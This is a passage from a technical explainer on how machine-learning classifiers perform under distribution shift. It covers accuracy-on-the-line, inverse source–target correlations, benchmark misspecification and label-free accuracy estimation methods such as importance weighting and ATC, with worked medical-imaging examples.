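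The explanation also requires the spread of the inputs to keep its shape. Image data vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equal noise in every direction changes that shape. On CIFAR-10 images with such noise, R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93. Fog, another corruption in the same test suite, gave an R² of 0.990. Source accuracy can therefore predict performance well under one corruption in a suite but poorly under another.

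A larger exception was Camelyon17, in which models detect tumours in tissue images and the target images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the target. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, and strong data augmentation, which artificially varies the training images, only reduced it. Miller and colleagues suggest that one cause may be that images from the same slide or hospital are similar, which makes the test set effectively smaller than its image count implies.

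### What could an evaluator infer from a line?

Suppose the new hospital in the scanner example has tested two classifiers on its own labelled images. One is the classifier with 92% accuracy on the source and 83% at the hospital, and the other scores 85% and 76%. A line through their probits predicts that a third classifier, with 95% source accuracy, will score about 87% at the hospital, which is above the required 85%. The hospital can make this prediction without running the third classifier on its images.

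The prediction is only valid if the third classifier lies on the line, and it is affected by sampling error in the two scores used to fit the line. It also requires labels from the hospital, although agreement-on-the-line, a later method that builds on this pattern, is meant to estimate the line without them. If nobody has tested any model on the target, the evaluator does not know the slope or the intercept. An evaluator who is confident that the slope is positive can still choose the model with the highest source accuracy, but cannot tell whether it is good enough on the target.

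A score on one target can also predict scores on another. If the probits for two targets are both exact linear functions of the source probit, each is a linear function of the other. Subject to further research, Miller and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect a linear relationship for a new shift that is similar to shifts where one has already appeared.

Looser relationships carry over less well. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely points follow a straight line, from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising one. If source scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with scores on two targets, the correlation between the two targets' scores is at least

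r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If both correlations are 0.9, the minimum is 0.62. If both are 0.7, the minimum is just below zero, so a good score on one target may not predict a good score on the other.

### When does better source accuracy mean worse target accuracy?

Scatter around a rising line makes predictions less precise, but a falling line would make the source score misleading. Teney, Lin and colleagues note in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) that earlier studies had reported almost no inverse correlations. They found them on several real datasets when they tested a more diverse selection of models. The slope therefore depends on which models researchers include as well as on the data. A developer who trains every candidate similarly may see a rising line and miss a different kind of model that scores lower on the source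 and higher on the target.

Label noise (wrong labels in the training data) is one cause of a falling line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, first demonstrated this on a version of Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is less than 5. They flipped some of the training labels and trained networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The target data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Source and target accuracy rose together when there was little label noise, but with more noise, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose.

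They then trained over 400 networks on satellite images in which they had created a spurious correlation between region and label. With a label noise probability of 0.5, networks that fitted the training labels perfectly showed an inverse correlation. Networks trained on clean labels showed a positive one, despite the spurious correlation. Networks that had noisy labels but did not fit them all, for example because training stopped early, showed a weaker positive correlation. The reversal in this experiment thus required noisy labels and a perfect fit to them, and Sanyal and colleagues report evidence that it also required the spurious correlation.

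Their theory explains how memorising wrong labels can lead to errors under shift. In a linear model, some features determine the label and the rest, called *nuisance features*, are irrelevant to it. To fit a mislabelled example, the model has to distinguish it from similar, correctly labelled examples, and it can use nuisance features to do so. This may reduce accuracy on the source only slightly. But if the target shifts the nuisance features in a direction that opposes the model's weights, many small effects add up to a wrong answer.

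Let k be the number of nuisance features the model uses, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ be the average shift against those weights, σ a bound on the shift's random variation and C the largest score the model gives to a source example it classifies as positive. If C is at most kτγ, the probability that the shift turns such an example's answer negative is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

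With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the guaranteed minimum is 12% for 25 nuisance features, 89% for 50 and over 99.9% for 100. More training data does not necessarily help, because the same rate of label noise then produces more wrong labels to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets increased source accuracy and decreased target accuracy.

A noise probability of 0.5 is extreme, so the satellite experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not that it is common. Developers can check whether a model fits its training data perfectly and whether a sample of the labels contains many errors. If both are true, the model's source score is weaker evidence about its performance on the target. It would be sensible to compare the model with a version whose training stopped earlier, using labelled data from any shifted distribution.

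### Do benchmarks contain the shifts that cause harm?

If models readily learn spurious correlations, it is surprising that rising lines are so common and that plain training did as well as special methods in DomainBed. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute both results to the test sets, arguing that many popular benchmarks lack the changes in spurious correlations that would harm a model relying on them. Such a benchmark is *misspecified* for testing robustness to spurious correlations, even if its images look very different from those in the source data.

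They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a forerunner of this work, gives one such condition, which is that the non-causal correlations must reverse in the target or become weak enough relative to noise.

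Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the underlying problem with cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. Some invented numbers can show why the size of the change matters. Suppose 90% of the source photographs have the usual background. Model A ignores backgrounds and is right on 85% of photographs everywhere. Model B uses them, and is right on 97% of photographs with the usual background and 55% of the others. The results are

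- source, 90% usual backgrounds: A 85%, B 92.8%;
- first target, 80% usual backgrounds: A 85%, B 88.6%;
- second target, 50% usual backgrounds: A 85%, B 76%.

The first target weakens the spurious correlation, but B still scores higher. A scores higher only when the share of usual backgrounds falls below about 71%. A developer who tested only on the first target would conclude that B is better under shift, but A is better on the second target.

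Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line. By their theorem, these datasets do not meet the conditions for testing reliance on spurious features. The absence of a line doesn't show that a dataset meets those conditions, because a line can also disappear for other reasons, as it did when Miller and colleagues added equal noise in every direction. To build better benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which features go with which labels.

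"Misspecified" here means unsuited to a particular purpose. A test set of next year's satellite images may be a good guide to accuracy on that year's images even if it never exposes a spurious correlation, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that a model has no harmful dependence on one.

### Can a rising line conceal a falling one?

A test set can also contain harmful shifts that don't show up in its average score. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of standard test sets on which models with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy. Their method, OODSelect, starts with a large table of which models classified which target examples correctly. It then searches for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracies have the lowest possible correlation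 with their source accuracies.

Trying every subset is infeasible, so they give each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent. They minimise the correlation plus a penalty for departing from the chosen subset size. They used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and counted a correlation of −0.3 or below as inverse.

The table shows the largest such subset found among the sizes tried. All the correlations are between source accuracy and target accuracy across models. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few outlying models affect it less.

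| Target test set | Correlation, whole set | Subset's share of the set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of objects (VLCS) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
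| Wildlife photographs | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-rays provide the strongest evidence. The models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth collection, from a single institution. On 30,000 of its 71,433 images, both correlations were −0.99. The inverse subset exceeded half of the test set only for the X-rays, although the online comments come close.

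Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions do not change when they use rank correlation. Their results table does not support this for hospital 5 or the sketches, where the rank correlation on the subset is positive. The discrepancy matters to an evaluator choosing a model, because the choice depends on how the candidates rank.

The results on tissue images also seem to conflict with Miller and colleagues' finding of no precise linear relationship between source and target accuracy on Camelyon17. The range of models tested may explain the difference. A correlation across hundreds of models can be high because weak models do badly on every test set, even if the best models vary greatly on the target. Developers usually choose among the best models, so the correlation across all models may overstate how much source accuracy helps them choose.

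### Does choosing subsets by their results exaggerate the problem?

OODSelect looks for the worst case, so a negative correlation on the models used for the search would prove little. With enough examples to choose from, models with low source accuracy will do better on some of them by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose the settings and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation. They also repeated the test with different network families in the selection and test groups. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions remained the same.

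Random subsets usually kept the positive correlation of the whole set, so shrinking a test set is not enough to reverse it. Subsets of the most often misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero, which suggests that OODSelect does more than collect difficult cases. But the correlation was −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays and about as low on the hardest images from hospital 5.

These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the strongest results. However, they split only the models, and use the same target X-rays to select the subset and to make the final measurement. The results therefore show that the pattern extends to other models of the kinds tested, but they don't show that an evaluator could recognise the troublesome images in a new sample. To do that, the evaluator would need a description of the subset that they could apply in advance.

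Such descriptions are hard to find. Among the selected chest X-rays, 68% had a label for a group of pleural conditions (disorders of the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% in the full set. The proportions also differed by sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences are statistically significant, but a seven-point gap does not define a patient group. For the photograph collections, the researchers asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, but the descriptions were inconsistent. However, subsets of different sizes, selected separately, overlapped more than random ones would.

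The size of a subset can overstate the number of X-rays on which better models do worse. The correlation weakened from −0.99 at 30,000 images to −0.46 at 55,000 and −0.02 at 60,000, so the larger subsets probably combine a core of images on which better models do worse with many others that weaken the correlation. The averaging that Salaudeen and colleagues criticise in whole test sets also occurs within their subsets.

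A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. Suppose each extra point of source accuracy lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on 77% of the images but raises it by half a point on the whole set. Accuracy on the remaining 23% must then rise by about 2.5 points. A developer might accept that trade-off if the losses are spread across many patients, but not if they fall mainly on patients with one serious condition.

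Finally, errors in the target's labels could produce the same pattern. On a two-way task, a model with a true accuracy of 60% matches 40% of the wrong labels, while one with a true accuracy of 95% matches only 5%, so better models would score worse on mislabelled images. Salaudeen and colleagues report evidence against this explanation. They tested vision-language models, which had no task-specific training on the source, and found strong positive correlations on the selected subsets, including 0.94 for chest X-rays. If the subsets consisted mainly of mislabelled images, better vision-language models should have scored worse on them too. The researchers warn against treating the result as evidence that these models are robust, since the source may be as unfamiliar to them as the target, or both may have been in their training data.

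### Is a rising line what most deployments meet?

Salaudeen and colleagues discuss the view, which they associate with a 2022 study by Wenzel and others, that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps prediction across a whole target. If hospitals differ mostly in ways that leave the useful features intact, a developer who picks the model with the highest source accuracy will usually choose well. The results on subsets do not contradict this, because models with higher source accuracy still tended to do better on the complete set of chest X-rays. A hospital that cares only about average accuracy on similar images should prefer those models.

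However, the frequency of rising lines in benchmarks can't be assumed to hold in deployments, because researchers choose benchmarks for convenience and availability, not as a random sample of the places where people use models. Salaudeen and colleagues add that a biased association, such as one between occupation and gender, may appear in both training and test data. It then raises the average score on both but still harms the people it does not fit.

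A strong positive linear correlation between models' accuracies on different test sets is therefore good evidence for ranking models of the same kind by average accuracy under a shift similar to ones already tested. It is weak evidence about accuracy on a particular group, or on a target that may reverse a spurious correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference abstract that a positive correlation "can be" an artefact of averaging, which is suitably more cautious than the "is often" in their preprint.

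An evaluator with labelled target data can look for a reversal without testing thousands of models. At the new hospital, the evaluator need only compare the candidate classifiers separately on fixed images, portable images and any other group that staff have recorded. If the classifier with the best source accuracy does worse than another candidate on portable images, by more than sampling error can explain, its average accuracy does not justify choosing it for those patients.

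## When can accuracy be determined without labels?

An evaluator at the new hospital in the scanner example may have thousands of X-rays but no diagnoses. Counting scanner types gave an estimate of 83%, on the assumption that accuracy on each type stays the same. If the classifier is in fact right on only 45% of the new hospital's portable images, its overall accuracy is

0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 45% = 75%.

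The unlabelled images may look the same whether the model's accuracy is high or low, for instance if the hospital has a different rule for what counts as pneumonia. Even if an evaluator knew that accuracy on fixed-scanner images was still 95%, they could conclude only that overall accuracy is between 57% and 97%.

### Why are unlabelled data not enough?

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the problem is general. Suppose the evaluator knows the source distribution completely, labels included, and also knows exactly how often every input occurs in the target. Their Proposition 1 states that, without further assumptions, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if this knowledge fixes the target's relation of label to input, P(Y | X), uniquely. For a task with labels 0 and 1, the argument runs as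 follows:

1. If only one relation is possible, the evaluator can work out how likely the classifier is to be right on each input and average this over the target's inputs.
2. Suppose instead that two relations, R and R′, both fit everything the evaluator knows. They must differ on some inputs that occur in the target.
3. Take a classifier that answers 0 wherever R makes label 1 more likely than R′ does, and answers 1 wherever R makes it less likely. On all of these inputs, the classifier is wrong more often under R than under R′.
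4. On the remaining inputs R and R′ agree, so the classifier is wrong equally often under both. Its overall accuracy is therefore lower under R, but the evaluator's data are identical.

Step 3 chooses the classifier to suit the two relations, so the proposition doesn't rule out cases where errors happen to cancel out. For example, if accuracy at the new hospital were 97% on fixed images and 62% on portable ones, the overall figure would still be 83%. But a method meant to work for any classifier can't rely on that happening.

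It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift, not even average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues propose in the same paper. Every method needs an assumption that rules out all but one of the possible relations, whether or not its users state it. The two most common assumptions are covariate shift and label shift. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) lists a third, sparse joint shift, in which the joint distribution of the label and a few features may change, but the distribution of the other features given those stays the same.

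### Reweighting the source under covariate shift

If P(Y | X) is the same in the source and target, the evaluator can use *importance weighting*, which reuses the source labels and corrects only for how often each input occurs. Each source example gets the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the *density ratio*, where p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source and target. Target accuracy is then the average of w(x) · c over the source examples, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

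In the scanner example, if x is just the type of scanner, fixed images get the weight 0.60/0.90 = 2/3 and portable images get 0.40/0.10 = 4. The weighted accuracy is

2/3 × 0.90 × 95% + 4 × 0.10 × 65% = 83%,

as before.

The method also needs *overlapping support*: every kind of input in the target must occur in the source. If the source had no portable images, there would be none to give extra weight. *Beyond the Training Distribution* adds two conditions for sources in which only some cases have labels. Among cases with the same input, whether a case has a label must be unrelated to what that label is, and every kind of input must have some chance of being labelled. A lender that learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted may violate both conditions.

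Even with overlap, large weights make the estimate imprecise, because a few examples then determine most of it. A common measure is the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of unweighted examples that would be equally informative. For n source examples it is

(Σw)² / Σw² ≈ n / E_P[w²].

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that E_P[w²], the average squared weight, also controls the variance of the weighted error. In the scanner example this average is 2, so 1,000 source images give an effective sample size of about 500. If only 1% of the source images were portable, each of those would have a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would fall to about 61. The ten portable images among the 1,000 would then account for 40% of the estimate.

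One remedy is to shrink the weights by raising them to a power below 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance, and notes that the best power depends on unknown features of the problem. In the scanner example, a power of one half raises the effective sample size from 500 to about 870, but it also raises the accuracy estimate from 83% to 88.6%, so the classifier would appear to meet the hospital's 85% requirement. Shrinking the weights may help when training a model, but an evaluator who does it should also report the estimate with full weights.

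For whole images nobody knows p(x) or q(x), so the evaluator has to estimate their ratio. Cai and colleagues did this with a classifier that tells source from target. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) notes that an inaccurate ratio can lead to high variance when the weights are used to fit a model. It adds a preliminary model of the outcome to cancel the leading error from the estimated ratio. Another option is to weight by a simpler description of the input, such as scanner type. According to *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), earlier work found that this can increase the effective sample size, but the estimate is biased if the description leaves out a relevant change. Weighting by scanner type, for example, would miss a change in the make of the machine.

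Overlap is also hard to establish. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) place alternating source and target points along a line. Every source point has label 0 and every target point has label 1. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds, and when the points are closely spaced the two sets look almost the same. But a classifier that always predicts 0 is right on every source point and wrong on every target point. Giving the target points a tiny probability in the source would create overlap in principle, but a sample of realistic size would probably contain none of them. The same difficulty arises with real X-rays because no two are identical. Importance weighting therefore also depends on a judgement that similar images have similar labels.

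### Estimating class frequencies under label shift

Under label shift, the evaluator needs to know how often each class occurs in the target. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola) estimates this from the classifier's predictions. The distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so a fixed classifier makes the same mistakes on each class at the same rates. A *confusion matrix*, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, is therefore the same in source and target if it is expressed as rates within each true class.

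With two classes, let a be the share of positives that the classifier calls positive, b the share of negatives that it wrongly calls positive, and r the share of all target cases that it calls positive. If π is the unknown share of positives in the target, then

r = aπ + b(1 − π), so π = (r − b)/(a − b).

Target accuracy is aπ + (1 − b)(1 − π). With more classes, the same step requires solving a system of linear equations.

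The paper's example is a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. It classifies about 0.1% of patients as positive for several months, and then 5% in January. The paper gives no error rates, but if the classifier detects 60% of cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of healthy patients, about 8.3% of patients in January would have pneumonia, and accuracy would have fallen from 99.9% to 96.7%. The classifier's count of positives would understate the outbreak by more than a third.

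Lipton and colleagues' estimator requires that label shift holds, that every class in the target occurs in the source, and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, invertible means that a and b differ. The classifier may be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the closer a and b are, the more the estimator magnifies sampling error. If a is 90% and b is 30%, an error of one percentage point in r becomes an error of 1.7 points in π. If a is 55% and b is 45%, it becomes ten points. The paper's experiments used artificial label shifts, so they show that the estimator works when label shift holds, but not how often it holds in practice.

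*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes an alternative that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its answers and estimates the class frequencies by maximum likelihood. This method assumes the probabilities are correct for the source data, so it depends more on calibration. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) points out that unlabelled inputs alone may not give a reliable estimate when they are scarce or the classifier separates the classes poorly.

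A weaker assumption can also be enough. At the new hospital, for example, pneumonia may have become more common among patients with portable X-rays but not among the others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that overall error is identifiable if a and b stay the same within each group and the evaluator knows each target case's group. The evaluator then estimates π separately for each group and averages the groups' error rates.

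### One set of data, two accuracies

Assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift can lead to different accuracy estimates from the same data. For example, a task might have a single binary feature x, which the classifier uses as its prediction. In the source, half of the cases are positive, and x = 1 for 90% of positives and 30% of negatives, so the classifier is right on 80% of cases. In the target, x = 1 for 78% of cases, compared with 60% in the source.

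Under covariate shift, a case with x = 1 is still positive with probability 75%, and a case with x = 0 is still negative with probability 87.5%. Accuracy is therefore

0.78 × 75% + 0.22 × 87.5% = 77.8%.

Under label shift, the share of positives is (0.78 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 80%, and accuracy is

0.80 × 90% + 0.20 × 70% = 86%.

The table shows how each assumption fills in the missing labels.

| | Source | Target, covariate shift | Target, label shift |
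|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, positive (right) | 45% | 58.5% | 72% |
| x = 1, negative (wrong) | 15% | 19.5% | 6% |
| x = 0, positive (wrong) | 5% | 2.75% | 8% |
| x = 0, negative (right) | 35% | 19.25% | 14% |
| All cases with x = 1 | 60% | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77.8% | 86% |

The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the classifier has become better or worse. Both calculations are correct, and the target data can't show which assumption holds.

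Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping normal distributions. They also claim that the two error estimates differ for every classifier, which is too strong, and their derivation has a sign error in one term. If x = 1 for 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in the example above, both assumptions give an accuracy of 80%, however often x = 1 in the target. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the estimates differ. An evaluator can calculate both estimates to see whether the choice between these two assumptions matters for a given classifier.

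Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, found a similar ambiguity in data from a music streaming service. Their model predicts which users will stop subscribing, partly from how active they are. Recorded activity can fall because users have lost interest and are more likely to leave, or because a fault in the data pipeline records zeros for people who are still listening. The researchers simulated both causes and measured the error in importance weighting's estimate of the model's F1-score, which combines the share of predicted leavers who leave with the share of actual leavers the model identifies.

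The wrong correction can be worse than none, at least for these simulated shifts. When behaviour changed, importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that performance had stayed the same. When the pipeline failed, importance weighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. A method that treats the change as a recording fault was off by 0.41 when behaviour changed and by 0.05 when the pipeline failed. When both happened at once, each method did worse than assuming no change.

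### Would more unlabelled data help?

In the worked example, 1,000 unlabelled cases would be enough to estimate the 78% figure to within about 2.6 points, and a million to within 0.1 points, but the gap between 77.8% and 86% would remain.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. The aim is to include the true label with a given probability in every class, while keeping the sets small. They construct two targets with identical inputs. In both, a certain class occurs in one region of the inputs. In the second target, it also occurs in another region, where the classifier's scores make it look implausible, so a rule has to be more lenient to include the true label there often enough. Without target labels,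 a rule must treat both targets alike, even with unlimited unlabelled data. If it is lenient enough for the second target, it returns needlessly large sets on the first.

The result applies when the shift is unrestricted. Han and colleagues say it doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or another stated link between source and target. When they tested pure label shift, thresholds set separately for each class on source data kept reliability close to the intended level.

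An older approach avoids assuming a particular kind of shift and gives an upper bound on target error instead of an estimate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that, apart from a term for sampling error,

target error ≤ source error + d/2 + λ.

The middle term, d/2, measures how different the source and target inputs are. It is the largest difference between how often two classifiers disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs, taken over all pairs of classifiers of a chosen type. Measuring it requires no labels. The last term, the *joint error* λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of that type can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier of that type does well on both distributions.

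The worked case has only four possible classifiers: always 0, always 1, x, and the opposite of x. Source error is 20% and d/2 is 18%, so the evaluator can measure 38% of error in total. Adding the joint error, which is 34% under label shift and 42% under covariate shift, gives upper bounds of 72% and 80% on target error. The actual target errors are 14% and 22%, so the bound is too loose to serve as an estimate. The evaluator also can't calculate the bound without target labels, because the joint error depends on them, and the measurable 38% is not guaranteed to be an upper bound by itself.

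*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) derives a tighter guarantee with a new training objective that requires no target labels, but the guarantee still includes λ. According to the paper, λ is unavoidable in the worst case and generally cannot be estimated without target labels. The paper also warns that reweighting the source to resemble the target can increase λ by any amount. The measurable part of the bound would then improve while the overall guarantee got worse, and the evaluator could not tell.

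### Which assumptions can an evaluator test?

Unlabelled data can refute the assumption of label shift but can't confirm it. Under label shift, the target's input distribution must be a mixture of the source's input distributions for each class. In the worked case, the share of target inputs with x = 1 must therefore lie between 30% and 90%. If it were 95%, the estimated share of positives would be 108%, and with a large enough sample the evaluator could reject label shift.

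Additional features make the test stronger. Suppose a second feature is present in 40% of positives and 20% of negatives in the source. If 80% of the target cases are positive, label shift implies that the feature is present in 36% of them. Finding it in 50% of a large target sample would refute the assumption. Lipton and colleagues propose a general version of this check, which weights the source examples by the estimated class frequencies and compares their inputs with the target's. The check is useless in the original worked case because the evaluator has already used the only available number, the 78%, to estimate the share of positives.

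Unlabelled data cannot refute covariate shift, unlike label shift, as long as the supports overlap, because any change in the inputs is compatible with an unchanged P(Y | X). A target that passes the test for label shift could therefore also be a case of covariate shift. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that such assumptions cannot be verified without target labels.

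The supporting conditions are easier to check. The evaluator can estimate the confusion matrix from source data alone and see whether it is invertible. They can also look for target inputs unlike anything in the source, which would cast doubt on overlap, though with images this depends on how they measure similarity. It is harder to tell whether the target contains a new class, because a new disease may produce familiar-looking X-rays. A change in the share of positive predictions shows that the inputs have changed, but the data can also change without affecting that share.

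The main assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of how the data arise. Label shift is more plausible where the label causes the input, and covariate shift where the input causes the label. Lipton and colleagues warn that neither holds if a hidden variable affects both the input and the label. Severity of illness could be such a variable in the scanner example, since it affects both the type of scanner that staff use and the chance of pneumonia. Records of the process can also help. In the streaming example, a log of the failed pipeline would reveal the fault, which the activity figures could not.

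If two assumptions remain plausible, the evaluator can report the accuracy under each. In the worked case, these accuracies are 77.8% and 86%. If one of the two assumptions is right, the evaluator can approve the classifier for a use that requires 75%, but needs labels for a use that requires 85%.

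## How do methods predict accuracy from unlabelled data?

Importance weighting and the label-shift estimator rest on stated assumptions about how the data have changed. Newer methods use the model's outputs on the target, the distance between source and target, or how often several models agree, all of which an evaluator can observe directly. These methods also need assumptions, because accuracy is not identifiable without them, but their assumptions are partly about the model's behaviour and are easier to overlook.

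### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the target, which can be computed without source data. If the classifier is calibrated on the target, this average equals its accuracy. However, Garg and colleagues point out that networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on an unfamiliar target. The usual calibration method, *temperature scaling*, divides a network's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose the number that works best on source validation data, and it may be wrong for the target.

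*Difference of confidences* (DoC) corrects for any miscalibration that is already visible on the source. As Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, define it,

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence).

The classifier does not have to be calibrated, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy must be the same on source and target. For example, if it is overconfident by six points on the source, it must also be overconfident by six points on the target.

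Suppose a two-class classifier gets eight of ten validation images right, and its confidences are

- validation: 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60;
- target: 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.72, 0.68, 0.61, 0.55.

The averages are 86.3% and 78.3%. Average confidence therefore gives an estimate of 78.3%, while DoC gives 80 − (86.3 − 78.3) = 72%.

### Average thresholded confidence

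ATC, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, counts confident answers instead of averaging confidences. It has three steps:

1. Measure the error on the validation data, here 20%.
2. Find a threshold that 20% of the validation confidences fall below. Two of the ten must be below it, so it lies between 0.70 and 0.80, say at 0.75.
3. Report the share of target confidences above the threshold as the accuracy. Six of the ten are above 0.75, so the estimate is 60%.

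The same twenty numbers have now produced estimates of 78.3%, 72% and 60%. The DoC estimate changes whenever the average confidence changes, but the ATC estimate changes only when confidences cross the threshold. For example, if the highest confidences on the target data all dropped to 0.80, the DoC estimate would fall but the ATC estimate would stay the same.

With so few validation images, the threshold is uncertain. Any value between 0.70 and 0.80 satisfies step 2, but a threshold of 0.71 gives an estimate of 70% and one of 0.79 gives 50%. A larger validation set narrows this range because the gaps between neighbouring confidences are smaller.

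ATC doesn't require every answer above the threshold to be right. Suppose the two validation mistakes had confidences of 0.95 and 0.60. ATC then counts one wrong answer as right (0.95) and one right answer as wrong (0.70), and the two errors cancel out. In general,

accuracy = share above the threshold − share above it but wrong + share below it but right.

Step 2 makes the last two terms equal on the source, but the method implicitly relies on them also being equal on the target. If three of the six confident target answers were wrong and only one of the other four were right, the true accuracy would be 40%, not the predicted 60%.

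Garg and colleagues also use a version of ATC that scores each image by negative entropy, which takes all the class probabilities into account. With three classes, the probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same confidence, but the second set has higher entropy and so a lower score. Temperature scaling can change ATC's estimate when there are more than two classes, because it can change how the images rank by score. With two classes, the ranking stays the same, and so does the estimate.

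### When does the threshold carry over to the target?

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple model with one invariant and one spurious feature. The invariant feature x has the same sign as the label (+1 or −1), and its magnitude is uniformly distributed over a fixed range. The spurious feature s is +1 or −1 and usually equals the label in the source. The target differs only in how often s equals the label. A linear classifier uses both features, and its confidence rises with the magnitude of its score.

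For a numerical case, let the size of x range from 0.2 to 1.2, let s match the label in 90% of source examples, and let the classifier answer with the sign of x + 0.5s. The argument is then as follows:

1. When s matches the label, the two terms add up. The classifier is always right, and its score has a size of at least 0.7.
2. When s does not match, the terms oppose each other. The classifier is wrong if the size of x is below 0.5, which is true of 30% of the mismatched examples. Source error is therefore 10% × 30% = 3%.
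3. ATC needs a threshold with 3% of the source below it. Scores smaller than 0.15 occur only in mismatched examples where the size of x is between 0.35 and 0.65. These are 30% of the mismatched examples, so 0.15 is the threshold.
4. If 70% of the target examples are mismatched, target error is 70% × 30% = 21%. The share below the threshold is also 70% × 30%, so ATC's estimate is exactly right.

The proof covers any such classifier that gives x a positive weight. It works because the low-confidence share of the mismatched group equals that group's error rate, whatever the group's size. It also requires the classifier to have lower confidence in its mistakes than in any matched example. If a real network has just as much confidence in its mistakes as in matched examples, a confidence threshold cannot identify the group that contains them.

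The estimate also has sampling error, which in this model depends on the number of mismatched source examples. A validation set of 1,000 would contain only about 100.

ATC can become biased if the range of x changes. Suppose the size of x extends only to 0.6 in the target. The classifier is wrong on 75% of mismatched examples, but only 62.5% of them fall below the threshold. With 70% mismatched, true accuracy is 47.5% and ATC's estimate is about 56%. The target no longer contains the examples between 0.6 and 0.65, which the classifier got right with low confidence and which had offset its more confident mistakes. Garg and colleagues describe this kind of overestimate when the range shrinks. In this example, however, shrinking the range only to 0.7 would not bias the estimate, because the error rate and the low-confidence share would both double.

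### Spread and stability of predictions

Confidence has another weakness, which is that a network can be sure of every answer and give the same answer to every image. Deng and colleagues therefore also consider *dispersity*, the spread of predictions across classes. Their preferred measure, the *nuclear norm*, combines it with confidence. Put the model's class probabilities in a matrix P with one row for each of n images and one column for each of k classes. The score is

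‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) · n),

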